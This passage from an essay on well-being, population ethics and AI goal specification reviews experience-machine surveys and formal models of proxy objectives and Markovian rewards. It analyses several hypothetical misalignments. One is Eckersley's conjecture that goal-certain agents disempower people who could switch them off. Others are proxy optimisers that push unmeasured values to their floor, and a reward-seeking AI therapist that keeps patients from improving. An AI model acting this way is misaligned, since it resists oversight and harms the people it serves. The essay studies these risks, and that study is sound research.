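Eckersley thinks these theorems should change how engineers build AI systems. A program that allocates doctors' time, or advises a court on whom to imprison, weighs some people's lives against others', whether or not its designers meant it to. Learning the goal from human feedback doesn't solve the problem, because any complete ranking the system ends up with must break one of Arrhenius's conditions. Eckersley recommends that systems making high-stakes decisions use incomplete rankings instead.

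A ranking that leaves some populations incomparable can fail a condition without contradicting it. For example, inequality aversion requires 1,010 people at welfare level 2 to be at least as good as 10 people at level 101 and 1,000 at level 1. A ranking contradicts this condition if it places the second population above the first. Eckersley says that a ranking satisfies the condition "uncertainly" if it treats the two as incomparable.

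We might hope to leave just this one comparison open and keep the other three conditions in full. Eckersley proves that we can't:

1. By egalitarian dominance, 1,010 people at 3 are better than 1,010 people at 2.
2. By the quality condition, 10 people at 100 are at least as good as 1,010 people at 3.
3. By dominance addition, the mixed population is at least as good as 10 people at 100.
4. By transitivity, the mixed population is better than 1,010 people at 2. So the comparison isn't open after all, and inequality aversion is false.

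The same reasoning applies wherever we put the gap, so every such circle needs at least two gaps. For instance, we could leave both inequality aversion and the quality condition open.

In a longer circle of populations, both gaps in the ranking can fall under the same condition, as they do in Parfit's series from A to Z. Parfit left steps in that series unranked because he thought that sharing welfare more equally meant losing great art, deep love and the other best things in life.

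Arrhenius doubts that the best things in life have to be lost. A life could be splendid for sixty years and horrible for the next twenty, so that on the whole it is barely worth living, and still contain the same best things as a life in A. We can therefore get from A to a vast population of such lives by spreading suffering around, without making any of the best things worse. A population with only muzak and potatoes is better still, by egalitarian dominance, if everyone in it is slightly better off than these people. So Parfit's appeal to the loss of art and love can't show that A is better than Z, even when Z is at its drabbest.

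An agent with gaps in its ranking still has to act. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, search for a better option, treat the options as equally good or do research to break the tie, but he concedes that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing is itself a choice if patients are waiting for a doctor. Choosing at random can leave everyone worse off after a series of choices. Suppose the agent leaves inequality aversion and the quality condition open, and starts with 1,010 people at 3. It may swap them for 10 people at 100, which is incomparable, then for the mixed population, which is at least as good, and then for 1,010 people at 2, which is incomparable again. Everyone has gone from 3 to 2, although the agent never chose an option it ranked below the one it had. The graduate who kept changing careers could protect herself by settling on one completion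 of her preferences, but if this agent does the same, its completion must break one of the four conditions.

Eckersley also proposes giving the agent probabilities for different complete rankings. Each ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of breaking them must add up to at least 100 percent, and at least one must be 25 percent or more. In the most even case, each condition has a 75 percent chance of being right. An agent that always moved to whichever of two populations was probably better would then cycle through the same populations forever. To solve this, Eckersley suggests that the agent act only if one option is clearly the most likely to be best, and otherwise ask for supervision.

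The theorems don't establish the claim in Eckersley's subtitle that an artificial general intelligence "should not have a utility function". They apply equally to lexical rankings that no utility function can represent, and to rankings with gaps, which can't fully satisfy the conditions either. A designer who rejects one condition can use a utility function without contradiction, as a total utilitarian does by rejecting the quality condition. Eckersley's better argument is that experts and voters disagree about which condition to reject, so it would be irresponsible for an engineer to decide for everyone. That is a good reason for a system to stop and ask, but it is just as good a reason if the system's ranking is a list of rules with no numbers.

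Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended goals will nearly always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain goals won't, unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither claim, and the exception could be large, because people who might switch an agent off threaten almost any objective it could have, including all the ones it is unsure about.

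## Surveys and experiments on what people value

Philosophers often report what most people would say about a case without asking them. Nozick assumed we would turn down the experience machine, and Ross assumed few of us would hesitate between his two worlds. Since about 2010, researchers have put some of these cases to students, online workers and the general public. Economists have meanwhile asked people whether they would take the job or flat they expect to make them happier.

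People's answers are evidence about psychological hedonism and about how common an intuition is, but they can't show directly what is good. Most people value wealth, but a monk who doesn't is not necessarily making a mistake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* therefore treats Nozick's argument as an inference to the best explanation. On this reading, most people care about living in reality, and the best explanation is that reality is worth caring about. The inference fails if something else explains their answers better, so researchers have designed many of the experiments to look for other explanations.

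### Who refuses the machine, and why

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's original case to 79 first-year students of marketing and philosophy. Sixty-six (84 percent) preferred reality. So Nozick was right about what most people would say, at least in these classes.

Weijers also asked the students to explain their choice, and many of the explanations had little to do with the value of reality. About a third of those who refused ignored the terms of the case, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Another 9 percent said that coming out every two years would be depressing, which is a hedonist reason to refuse, and 12 percent gave explanations too vague to use. If these groups don't overlap, only about 30 of the 79 students refused for a reason that could count against hedonism.

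Weijers also set aside students who called the machine scary or unnatural, because he thought they had an overactive imagination. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is unfair, since the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's reasons for refusing to plug in. The objection seems right, though some of these students may just have been thinking of *The Matrix*, a film in which machines enslave the people they plug in.

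In 2018, Guido Löhr tested whether philosophers follow the instructions in Nozick's experience machine case better than other people. He found that 46 percent of the philosophers who chose reality had ignored the terms of the case or added to them, against 39 percent of other people. One philosopher refused to plug in because his girlfriend would be sad, although Nozick lets everyone else plug in too. Philosophers were also only slightly more consistent than other people when Löhr changed the details. These results make it hard to dismiss the surveys on the grounds that experts have better intuitions about the machine.

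### Finding out that you are already inside

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the question, as Kolber had suggested. He asked undergraduates to imagine being told that they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine because its operators had connected the wrong person. They could stay and forget the conversation, or go back to their real lives.

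De Brigard told one group nothing about their real lives, a second group that they were really inmates of a maximum security prison, and a third that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 percent of the first group chose reality, compared with 13 percent of the prison group and 50 percent of the Monaco group.

Each group had only 24 students, so when 50 percent of a group chose an answer, the share among students in general could be anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent. The prison result also shows little by itself, because almost anyone would prefer an ordinary life to a prison cell. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes only the 13 percent, which makes the reversal look much larger than it was.

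In De Brigard's Monaco scenario, the machine provides the life the student already has. The life in Monaco is real and presumably more pleasant, so both a hedonist and someone who cares about reality have reason to leave the machine. Yet half of the students stayed, and De Brigard thinks the reason was status quo bias.

Psychologists have found the same bias in everyday choices. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes an experiment that rewarded students at random with either a mug or a chocolate bar. Only about 10 percent accepted an offer to swap. In another study, some electricity customers had a reliable but expensive supply and others had a cheaper one with more power cuts. Researchers showed both groups six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 percent of each group preferred their current combination, and only 6 percent preferred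 the other group's.

But a student who stays in the machine may be attached to the people in her life, which is different from preferring a mug because it is already on her desk. De Brigard also tried a version that said life outside was nothing like the life the student had known, and 59 percent chose to stay. Basil Smith put more stress on having to start again from nothing, and 71 percent of a broader sample from two countries chose to stay. These people may have been irrationally cautious, or they may have thought that losing all their friends would be bad for them.

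In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as *Second Life*. This is weak evidence about the experience machine, because real people control the other characters in *Second Life*.

### Advice for Boris

Weijers tried to remove the status quo from the choice. In his scenario, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other permanently, and he will forget having chosen. Weijers told the students to ignore the effects on anyone else and say what would be best for Boris.

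Of 77 students, 54.5 percent said that Boris, a stranger whose past was split between the machine and reality, should choose the machine, compared with 16 percent who would enter Nozick's. In a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) attributed 16 points of this difference of about 40 percentage points to rewording the case to reduce distractions, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to splitting the stranger's past. With all three changes, the share who rejected the machine was still a little over half of what it was in Nozick's case.

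A sample of this size has a margin of error of about 11 points, so we can't tell from it whether most students would send Boris into the machine. In an earlier survey, 75 of 124 students said he should go in. Those students were told that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, while students in the later survey were told only that it felt as if they did. Either the loss of autonomy or chance might explain the slightly lower figure in the later survey.

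Weijers concludes that Boris's case gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only experiences matter to welfare. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, argues that the case is not a fair test of hedonism, because Boris gets far more pleasure in the machine. Someone can think that reality makes a life better but that a great deal of extra pleasure makes up for losing it.

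Rowland therefore told 81 online workers that Boris would be equally happy either way. Seventy-three of them, or 90 percent, said he should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight either seemed to have ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant after all.

The survey had no box for "it makes no difference", which is the answer a hedonist should give. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a mistake that severely undermines the study. That criticism is too harsh, because Rowland also asked people for their reasons, and only one of the 73 said that the choice didn't matter. If most had been indifferent, we would also expect them to have split about evenly between the boxes.

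A better objection is that Boris gives up nothing for reality in Rowland's version. Anyone even slightly unsure that hedonism is true therefore has a reason to choose reality, just as someone who doubts that a lottery ticket is worth anything will still accept a free one. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer also suspect that we prefer real lives in such comparisons because they do some good in the world, which isn't a judgement about welfare. Rowland's result supports the philosophers who think that most people share Kagan's intuition about the deceived businessman. It doesn't show how much people value reality, and Weijers's result suggests that many value it less than a large gain in pleasure.

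### Friends, pills and reality

In his 2018 surveys, Weijers asked 140 American online workers whether they should accept a permanent place in an experience machine, where they would meet no real people, only improved versions of everyone they liked. Forty-two percent said yes. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already decided to enter machines of their own. In that group, 68 percent said yes, although entering would still mean never having contact with the real people again.

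Weijers takes this to show that reality isn't worth much without the people we love, and thinks even the 42 percent is a problem for critics of hedonism. But the difference between the two surveys is also a problem for hedonists. In both, the machine offers the same pleasant experiences, including the experience of seeing one's friends. If people cared only about their own pleasure, it would matter where their real friends were only because that affects how much pleasure they could expect outside the machine. Some respondents may have reasoned that way, since a world that everyone they love has left would be lonely. Others may have felt guilty about leaving people behind, despite the instruction to ignore this. But the simplest explanation is that many people want to be with their actual friends.

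Weijers also found that people were more willing to enter if they were more interested in virtual reality or had felt depressed in the past week. He warned that he had tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these links may be flukes. The link with depression makes sense, though, because someone who is miserable has more pleasure to gain and perhaps less to lose.

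In a 2018 study, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared Nozick's machine with two pills, one that gives people pleasant experiences and another that improves their overall functioning. They designed the pills to be less invasive and disruptive than a machine. In the study, 29 percent of people accepted a short version of Nozick's machine, but 53 percent accepted the pill that gives pleasant experiences.

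Someone who takes the experience pill still sees her real friends and does her real job, but enjoys everything more. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that we therefore shouldn't compare the pill with the experience machine, which cuts people off from the world. This is a good reason not to treat the 53 percent who would take the pill as a corrected figure for the machine. It also makes the other 47 percent harder for a hedonist to explain, because they turned down extra pleasure even though they would have kept their friends and their grip on reality. Perhaps they wanted their feelings to fit what was happening to them, such as feeling sad at a funeral. They may also have worried about side effects.

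### Choosing the less happy option

People often choose between happiness and other things. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked 2,699 people about such choices. The respondents included patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, students at Cornell University and participants in a national telephone survey.

In one scenario, the choice is between a job that pays $80,000 and allows about 7.5 hours of sleep a night and one that pays $140,000 but has unusual hours and allows less sleep. Other scenarios involve choosing between an interesting course of study and a better career, low rent and a short commute, or time with family and money. The researchers asked people which option they thought they would choose and which they thought would give them more happiness or a more satisfying life.

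The two answers matched 83 percent of the time, so expected happiness is a very good guide to what people say they would choose. But we would also find this agreement if people wanted many things and were usually happier when they got them, as Butler thought.

The other 17 percent of cases are more informative, because Benjamin and colleagues found that the reversals were systematic. People tended to choose one option more often than they expected it to make them happier, whereas careless mistakes would have gone in both directions about equally often. A sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family and social status all helped to explain these choices, even after the researchers accounted for expected happiness. For example, a father might expect to be happier in the job with more sleep but choose the better-paid one because his children would benefit.

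This is better evidence against psychological hedonism than the experience machine, because nobody has to imagine tanks or electrodes. The father has already told the researchers which job he expects to make him happier. A hedonist who says he is really after the pleasure of being a good parent must therefore attribute to him an unconscious desire that contradicts his own forecast, and there is no independent evidence for one. The weakness of this evidence is that the choices were hypothetical. Someone who says she would take the demanding job for its purpose might choose the one that lets her sleep more when she actually has to decide.

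The result is harder to use against ethical hedonism, which can treat these choices as mistakes. Many people who aren't hedonists would agree that a lawyer who gives up happiness for status has chosen badly, though this is harder to say about the father.

*What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a newer survey, collected over a million choices about 126 aspects of well-being. People gave more weight to their families' well-being, financial security and health than to abstract goals such as happiness and life satisfaction. The survey shows how many attributes people care about when they choose, but not how many of these they value for their own sake. Financial security, for instance, is surely valuable mainly for what it makes possible and for the worry it prevents.

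### Happy or healthy

In *Would You Choose to Be Happy?* (2017), Matthew Adler, Paul Dolan and Georgios Kavetsos asked nearly 13,000 people in the UK and the US to compare pairs of lives. One life in each pair was high in happiness but low in something else, such as income, physical health, family, career success or education, and the other was the reverse.

People mostly chose the happier life. The main exception was health, which a considerable number chose over happiness. This result is much more favourable to happiness than the 2025 survey, but the two aren't necessarily inconsistent, because the questions differ. Someone whose values have diminishing returns can refuse an unhappy life with a good career, yet give up a little happiness for a little more security.

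The preference for health is hard to interpret. Respondents may think that health has final value, or they may doubt that anyone could stay happy for long with a serious illness, even if the question told them to assume it. They may also be thinking that illness could shorten a life and so reduce its total happiness.

In a follow-up, *Better the devil you know*, Adler, Dolan and colleagues (2021) asked 4,000 people in the UK and the US to choose between being happy and being physically healthy. Happier people were more likely to choose the happy life and healthier people the healthy one. Like the electricity customers, each group seems to favour what it already has. The pattern may also reflect experience, since a happy person knows better than a miserable one what happiness is like. Mill would have asked people who had experienced both, but they may have been happy and healthy at different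 ages and remember one much better than the other.

A government that wanted to set an exchange rate between happiness and health could therefore get different rates by asking different people. It could average their answers, but the average would depend partly on how many healthy people were in the sample.

### Life as a well-kept pet

*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, November 2026) reported a poll about the futures that AI companies describe as success. Blue Rose Research, an American polling firm, surveyed just over 2,000 people chosen to represent US adults. Sixty-five percent opposed a world without work, while 20 percent welcomed it. Fifty-nine percent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI.

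*Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026), a blog post presented as an interview with the AI model Claude, describes a question that compared people's future lives to those of well-cared-for pet dogs, blissful and free of material worries but with little role or control. Two thirds of respondents rejected this life. Claude says the result repeats Nozick's point that people want to do things, not just feel as if they had.

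That explanation is plausible, and it fits the finding by Benjamin and his colleagues that control and purpose affect people's choices separately from happiness. But the poll doesn't isolate the value of control as Rowland's survey isolates the value of reality. Respondents may not have believed that they would be blissful with nothing to do, and the comparison to a dog may have put them off. Even a hedonist has a good reason to turn down the offer, because people without any control could do nothing to protect their pleasures if the AI stopped treating them well.

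Teslo thinks that people sense this loss of leverage, even if they can't name it. She describes the poll as a rejection of AI that has gone right. That fairly describes the scenarios, but we can't tell from the percentages whether respondents believed that everything would go right. It would help to ask the same people about a life with equal bliss and real control, and about one in which the AI could never withdraw its care.

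### Adding happy and unhappy people

In *Population Ethical Intuitions* (2022), Lucius Caviola, David Althaus, Andreas Mogensen and Geoffrey Goodwin report nine experiments with 5,776 participants on how people judge whole populations.

Participants thought that a population needs more happy people than unhappy people to be good overall. If they assumed the happiness and unhappiness were equally intense, their view was closer to that of hedonists who give pain extra weight than to that of Bentham and Sidgwick.

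They also thought that creating a happy person makes the world better and creating an unhappy person makes it worse. Many philosophers find the second claim obvious but doubt the first. Narveson, for example, denied that we do anyone a favour by bringing her into existence. Defenders of his view often present it as common sense, but these results suggest that fewer people share it than they think.

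In experiments on total and average welfare, participants cared about both. Their concern for the average led them to favour adding suffering people to an already miserable world, as long as the new people suffered less than everyone else.

The average view has the same implication, and philosophers usually regard this as a decisive reason to reject the view. The participants seem to have accepted the implication, at least at first. When the researchers prompted them to reflect, their preference for the population with the better total grew stronger.

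This gives some support to Huemer's suspicion that we judge populations by imagining ourselves as members of them. Anyone who asks which miserable world she would rather be born into will choose the one with the higher average welfare, and may forget that the extra people need not have suffered at all. If the same habit produces the feeling that Z is worse than A, we should trust that feeling less.

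People who prefer a higher total in a simple comparison might still reject the repugnant conclusion after longer thought, because it requires preferring trillions of barely worthwhile lives (Z) to ten billion excellent ones (A). Whether people who care about both the total and the average should prefer Z also depends on how they combine the two. If they add the total to a fixed multiple of the average, they must prefer a large enough Z, because its total can grow without limit while its average stays just above zero. If they refuse to let the average fall below some level, they can prefer A however large Z becomes.

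## Mathematical models of agents given an incomplete goal

People care about so many things that nobody is likely to write all of them into an artificial agent's goal. Some are hard to measure, and a designer will forget others. The agent then maximises a *proxy objective*, which covers only part of what the designer cares about. The harm depends on what happens to the attributes left out, which we can work out exactly in a few simple models.

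### A goal with missing attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine a person who can change the world only through a robot. Their model has four parts:

- **Attributes:** the person cares about *L* attributes, and her utility function rises with each of them.
- **Resources:** a cost function, which also rises with each attribute, limits which combinations are possible.
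- **Floors:** each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- **Proxy:** the robot's goal depends on only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*, and it rises with each of those.

The robot changes the world bit by bit, with only the proxy to guide it. Theorem 1 is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its floor. The proof is by contradiction:

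1. Suppose the robot has finished, but one missing attribute, say freedom, is still above its floor.
2. Lower freedom slightly. The proxy stays the same, because it doesn't depend on freedom, and the change frees some resources.
3. Spend those resources on an attribute in the proxy, such as pleasure. The proxy rises.
4. So the robot had not maximised the proxy, and it can't have finished.

The second step relies on the strong assumption that the robot can always lower one attribute without changing the others. In the model, freedom is therefore never necessary for pleasure. This assumption is false for a government, but it may be true for the kind of agent Yudkowsky had in mind, which can redesign brains, so the theorem is best read as a result about very powerful agents.

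A hedonist can accept all of this. If only pleasure has final value, a goal that contains only pleasure isn't missing anything.

### Four attributes and one budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation website whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the levels of these four attributes. Users' attention and the space on the page are limited, so the squares of the levels can add up to at most 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure, while community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

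Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the site starts at (2, 2, 6, 6). Suppose the system raises the first two attributes together and lowers the other two by equal amounts to do so.

| Stage | Levels | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 2, 6, 6) | 4 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | (3.7, 3.7, 6, 6) | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Best point | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the starting total | (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
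| End | (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system has spare resources, so it can raise revenue and engagement without lowering anything else. It then starts trading away diversity and well-being, and for a while the gains outweigh the losses. Because the budget limits the sum of squares, each further unit of revenue uses more of it than the last. Going from 2 to 3 uses 5 units of the budget, and going from 6 to 7 uses 13. Past (5, 5, 5, 5), the losses in diversity and well-being outweigh every gain in the proxy, though anyone watching only the proxy would still see it improve.

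If the proxy is the plain sum of *J* attributes, the system ends up splitting the budget equally among them. Each reaches 10/√*J*, so the final total is 10√*J*. With four attributes, the best possible total is 20. A proxy with three of them ends at 17.3, and a proxy with one ends at 10. The more attributes there are, the further a proxy with only one falls short of the best possible total. With a hundred attributes and the same budget, it would still end at 10, while the best possible total would be 100.

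Whether the designers regret switching the system on also depends on where they started. If they started from (1, 1, 6, 6), a total of 14, they would end up very slightly better off.

### When the loss has no limit

The loss in this example is bounded because no attribute can fall below zero. Lowering the floor would make no difference by itself. The square of −3 is 9, the same as the square of 3, so pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. The loss can be unlimited only if the floor is low and every further cut frees at least some resources under the cost function.

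Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with a suitable cost function. True utility is *x* + *y*, where *x* is happiness and *y* is beauty, and a state is feasible if 2^*x* + 2^*y* is at most 20. If both attributes have a floor of zero, an agent that maximises happiness alone ends at about (4.25, 0). If we lower beauty's floor to −100, the agent ends at about (4.32, −100), giving up 100 units of beauty for 0.07 units of happiness. Its true utility is then roughly −96. We can make the loss as large as we like by lowering the floor further.

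Theorem 2 gives the condition for this. For every standard of true utility, however low, the states that meet the standard and stay within the resource limits, ignoring the floors, must form a *compact* set. Roughly, this means that no attribute can increase or decrease indefinitely without the state exceeding those limits or falling below the standard. If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes true utility below the standard, provided that the floor of a missing attribute is low enough. If it doesn't hold, this fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

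The condition tends to hold when attributes have diminishing returns or become harder to increase as they rise, as pluralists usually suppose. It fails when one attribute can replace another indefinitely at a good rate. In another of Neth's examples, *x* + *y* can be at most 5 and true utility is *x* + 2*y*. Each unit of *x* that the agent gives up allows one more unit of *y*, which is worth twice as much, so an agent that maximises *y* alone also maximises true utility.

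### Neth's alternative conditions

Neth thinks that compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it can hold even when the floors are too high to allow harm. For example, if happiness and beauty both start at 2 and have a floor of zero, maximising happiness raises true utility from 4 to about 4.25. Compactness holds here, but the floor stops the agent before it does any damage.

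The condition is too strong because no utility function with a lower limit can satisfy it, and a lower limit does not by itself make proxies safe. Suppose that a completely desolate world scores 0 and nothing can score less. The condition fails, yet an agent with the wrong goal could still turn a good world into one that scores close to 0.

Neth proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal balance:** in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one missing attribute is above its floor.
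- **Actual balance:** some missing attribute is above its floor now, and every feasible state that puts it at its floor is worse than the present state.

Together with Theorem 1, minimal balance implies that maximising the proxy never leads to the best state, and actual balance implies that it eventually leads to a worse state than the present one. Actual balance requires only a ranking of states, not amounts of utility, and the ranking can leave some pairs of states unranked. So it can apply to someone like the graduate who can't rank law against the clarinet.

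These conditions are easier to apply than compactness, but they don't settle the philosophical dispute. For an agent that maximises pleasure, actual balance holds if a world without any freedom would be worse than ours however pleasant it was, which a hedonist denies. Neth provides a way to get from that value judgement to a prediction about what kind of world the agent will bring about.

Actual balance is also a stronger condition than necessary. On the recommendation site, a state with no diversity and the other three attributes equal has a total of 17.3, which is better than the starting total of 16. The same is true for community well-being, so actual balance fails, even though the system ends at 14.1, below the starting total. It is enough that the present state is better than every feasible state in which *all* the missing attributes are at their floors. The best of those states has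 a total of 14.1, so this weaker condition holds and correctly implies that the system ends up worse than it started.

Neth suggests measuring the damage by comparing the final state with either the best feasible state or the starting state. On the recommendation site, the loss is 5.9 units of utility by the first measure and 1.9 by the second. If the designers could find out and measure the complete goal for less than 5.9 units, they should do that instead of letting the system maximise the proxy to the end. All these results are about the long run, however, and the model doesn't specify how soon the damage starts.

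### All the attributes at the wrong exchange rates

A goal that includes everything people care about can still lead to very bad outcomes. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include every attribute and rise with each, but trade them off at different rates than the people they are meant to serve would. An agent with such a goal ends up on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of feasible outcomes where raising one attribute means lowering another. This frontier can include very bad outcomes. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the feasible levels of the attributes are bounded, some proxy of this kind leads to an outcome at or below a given level of true utility if and only if the frontier contains such an outcome.

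In their example, an agent runs a restaurant kitchen on a fixed budget. It cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and has accurate data on both. Better ingredients mean fewer meals, so the best achievable outcomes range from a few superb dinners to a vast number of dreadful ones. Even a goal that always rises with satisfaction, for a given number of meals, can reach its maximum where satisfaction is lowest.

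The same thing can happen on the recommendation site. Suppose the proxy includes all four attributes, but ad revenue has a weight of 10 and the others have a weight of 1. The system ends at about (9.9, 1, 1, 1), with a total of 12.8. This is worse than the 14.1 it reached when the designers left out two attributes and weighted the other two correctly.

Cross and colleagues also ask how accurate a proxy has to be. In a small model, an agent controls two railway switches that can be set in four ways. People rate the four results at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for a crash, 0. An agent that agrees about the first three but rates the crash at 1 will crash the trains, although it is right about three quarters of the possible results. In a larger model where the world varies continuously, no test of overall accuracy short of perfection is strict enough. A proxy that copies the human value function but adds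 a very thin spike at the worst possible state will pass the test and lead the agent to that state.

Cross and colleagues stress that they have proved only that such proxies exist, not that they are likely. They call the spike unnatural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with human values. To estimate the risk, we would need to know which value functions training tends to produce. Katja Grace's remark that computer-generated faces don't usually lack a nose is a guess about this. The theorems do show that a powerful agent can pass a test of its values, however strict, and still be unsafe.

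### Means rewarded as ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that adding something to an agent's goal can go very badly when that thing is good only as a means. A designer may make this mistake if she worries about leaving things out and so adds anything that seems good.

The model has three states: an ordinary state with no reward, a stepping stone with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward. From the stepping stone, the agent can stay put or move to the goal. After reaching the goal, it returns to the ordinary state, where it usually has to wait a long time before it reaches the stepping stone again. If the goal's reward is 100 and each attempt to leave the ordinary state has a 1 in 100 chance of success, an agent that always moves from the stepping stone to the goal gets an average reward of about 0.97 per step.

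Now suppose the designer assigns the stepping stone a reward of 5, a twentieth of the reward for the goal, because it leads to the goal. On this measure, always moving on gives about 1.03 per step, while standing on the stepping stone gives 5, so the agent stays there for ever. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst result possible in the model.

Marklund and colleagues describe how this could happen to an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients learn to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, first for a minute and then for longer. If the system earns a reward every time a patient holds out for a minute, and cured patients stop coming, it earns the most reward by never getting anyone past the first minute.

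The usual way of learning a reward from people's choices can inadvertently treat something they want only as a means as something they want for its own sake. Suppose Alice dislikes vegetables but picks them over ice cream for her health. If an assistant concludes that she enjoys vegetables, it will cook more of them, when it should look for healthier ice cream. The standard method accounts for each choice using only the rewards within the options compared, and ignores the future benefits the person expects. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the learned reward for a state equals the value of its prospects plus a constant.

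Their theorem about severe failure covers only the three-state model. They expect similar failures wherever the agent can't often reach the real goal but can stay indefinitely in an intermediate state that is worth little in itself. They leave a general proof to later work.

A designer can go wrong by putting too many goods in an agent's goal as well as too few. If hedonists are right that pleasure is the only final good, an agent that maximises pleasure plus knowledge might pile up knowledge that nobody enjoys. But an agent that maximises pleasure alone may let knowledge fall to its lowest possible level, which is a loss if pluralists are right that knowledge is a final good too. The designer therefore has to consider which things are worth having for their own sake.

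### Whether one reward is enough

Even a designer who knew the complete goal would still have to convey it to the agent. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) claim in *Reward is enough* that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and the abilities that go with it, such as learning and perception. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* sensibly separates this claim about where intelligence comes from and Sutton's claim about what goals are like.

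Silver and colleagues treat problems with several objectives as special cases, but *Scalar reward is not enough* argues that a single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with one entry. The paper also argues on practical grounds that an agent that learns about each reward separately can adapt almost at once when priorities change, whereas an agent that has seen only the total has to start learning again.

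These are good points, but the paper's argument from biology is weaker. Animals have separate drives for food, water, sex and relief from pain. Pain needs immediate attention and hunger can wait for hours, so the paper concludes that one signal could not combine these drives. But a difference in urgency doesn't rule out a single number, because the rule that combines the drives could give pain more weight now and hunger more weight this evening.

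The more serious objection is that weighted sums, which Silver and colleagues offer as a way to combine objectives, can rule out a compromise that many people would choose. Suppose three options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for pleasure and freedom. If pleasure has a weight of *w* and freedom a weight of 1 − *w*, the weighted sums are 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. Whatever *w* is, at least one of the first two sums is 5 or more, so the compromise never wins. Multiplying the two scores does select it, because its product is 16 and the other two products are 0. A product is also a single number, so the example counts against weighted sums but not against utility functions in general.

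The compromise also looks less attractive if the choice is repeated. Someone who alternates between the two extremes averages (5, 5), which is higher than (4, 4) on both attributes. Alternating doesn't help someone who has to choose only once, or who can't bear a day without any freedom.

### What a reward without memory can express

Using the product as the reward would not fix the problem if the reward is *Markovian*, as rewards in reinforcement learning usually are. Each Markovian reward depends only on the current state and action, and the agent maximises the sum of these rewards over time. Someone who alternates between the extremes has plenty of pleasure and plenty of freedom by the end of the year, although the product is zero every day. To reward a high product of the yearly totals, we would need to keep track of what had happened so far.

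A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each state. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that if one Markovian reward ranks all policies in the same order as some combination of several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards gives that order too. A single Markovian reward therefore cannot represent lexical priority, judging a policy by its worst-scoring reward, counting how many rewards reach a threshold, or maximising one reward while keeping another above a minimum. The only exceptions are trivial, such as when no policy falls below the minimum. Skalse and Abate note that the result resembles Harsanyi's theorem, with rewards in place of people.

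Markovian rewards can't express ordinary caution about risk either. If someone values hours of philosophy by their square root, how much she minds a gamble depends on how many hours she has already had, which a Markovian reward leaves out. Skalse and Abate prove that, unless the agent discounts the future very steeply, two Markovian rewards whose totals order possible histories the same way have totals that differ only by rescaling and adding a constant. Taking the square root of a total changes it in a different way, so the result can't be the total of a Markovian reward.

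They also discuss goals that concern what an agent *could* do, such as always being able to return to the starting point. Freedom seems to be a goal of this kind, since a woman who never logs in to Facebook is still freer if she could. For any one environment that we know in full, some ordinary reward ranks policies correctly. But apart from trivial cases, no single reward does so in every environment. A designer who wanted to protect freedom with a reward would have to work out, for each new environment, which states leave people's options open.

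However, some Markovian reward can always make one particular policy come out best, as long as that policy involves no randomness and depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate think this is too easy a test, because agents in complicated environments seldom find the best policy, so it matters how the reward ranks the others. The result also helps only a designer who already knows what the agent should do.

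A Markovian reward cannot express some simple tasks, even when there is only one objective. Suppose a robot visits a plant every morning and evening and should water it exactly once a day, at either time. Let watering be worth *m* in the morning and *e* in the evening, compared with not watering. The two correct options are equally good, so *m* = *e*. Both are better than letting the plant dry out, so *m* is positive. But then watering twice earns 2*m*, more than watering once, even though it drowns the plant. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that such tasks exist and provides efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward whenever there is one. In this example, a Markovian reward works if the robot's state includes whether it has watered the plant that day.

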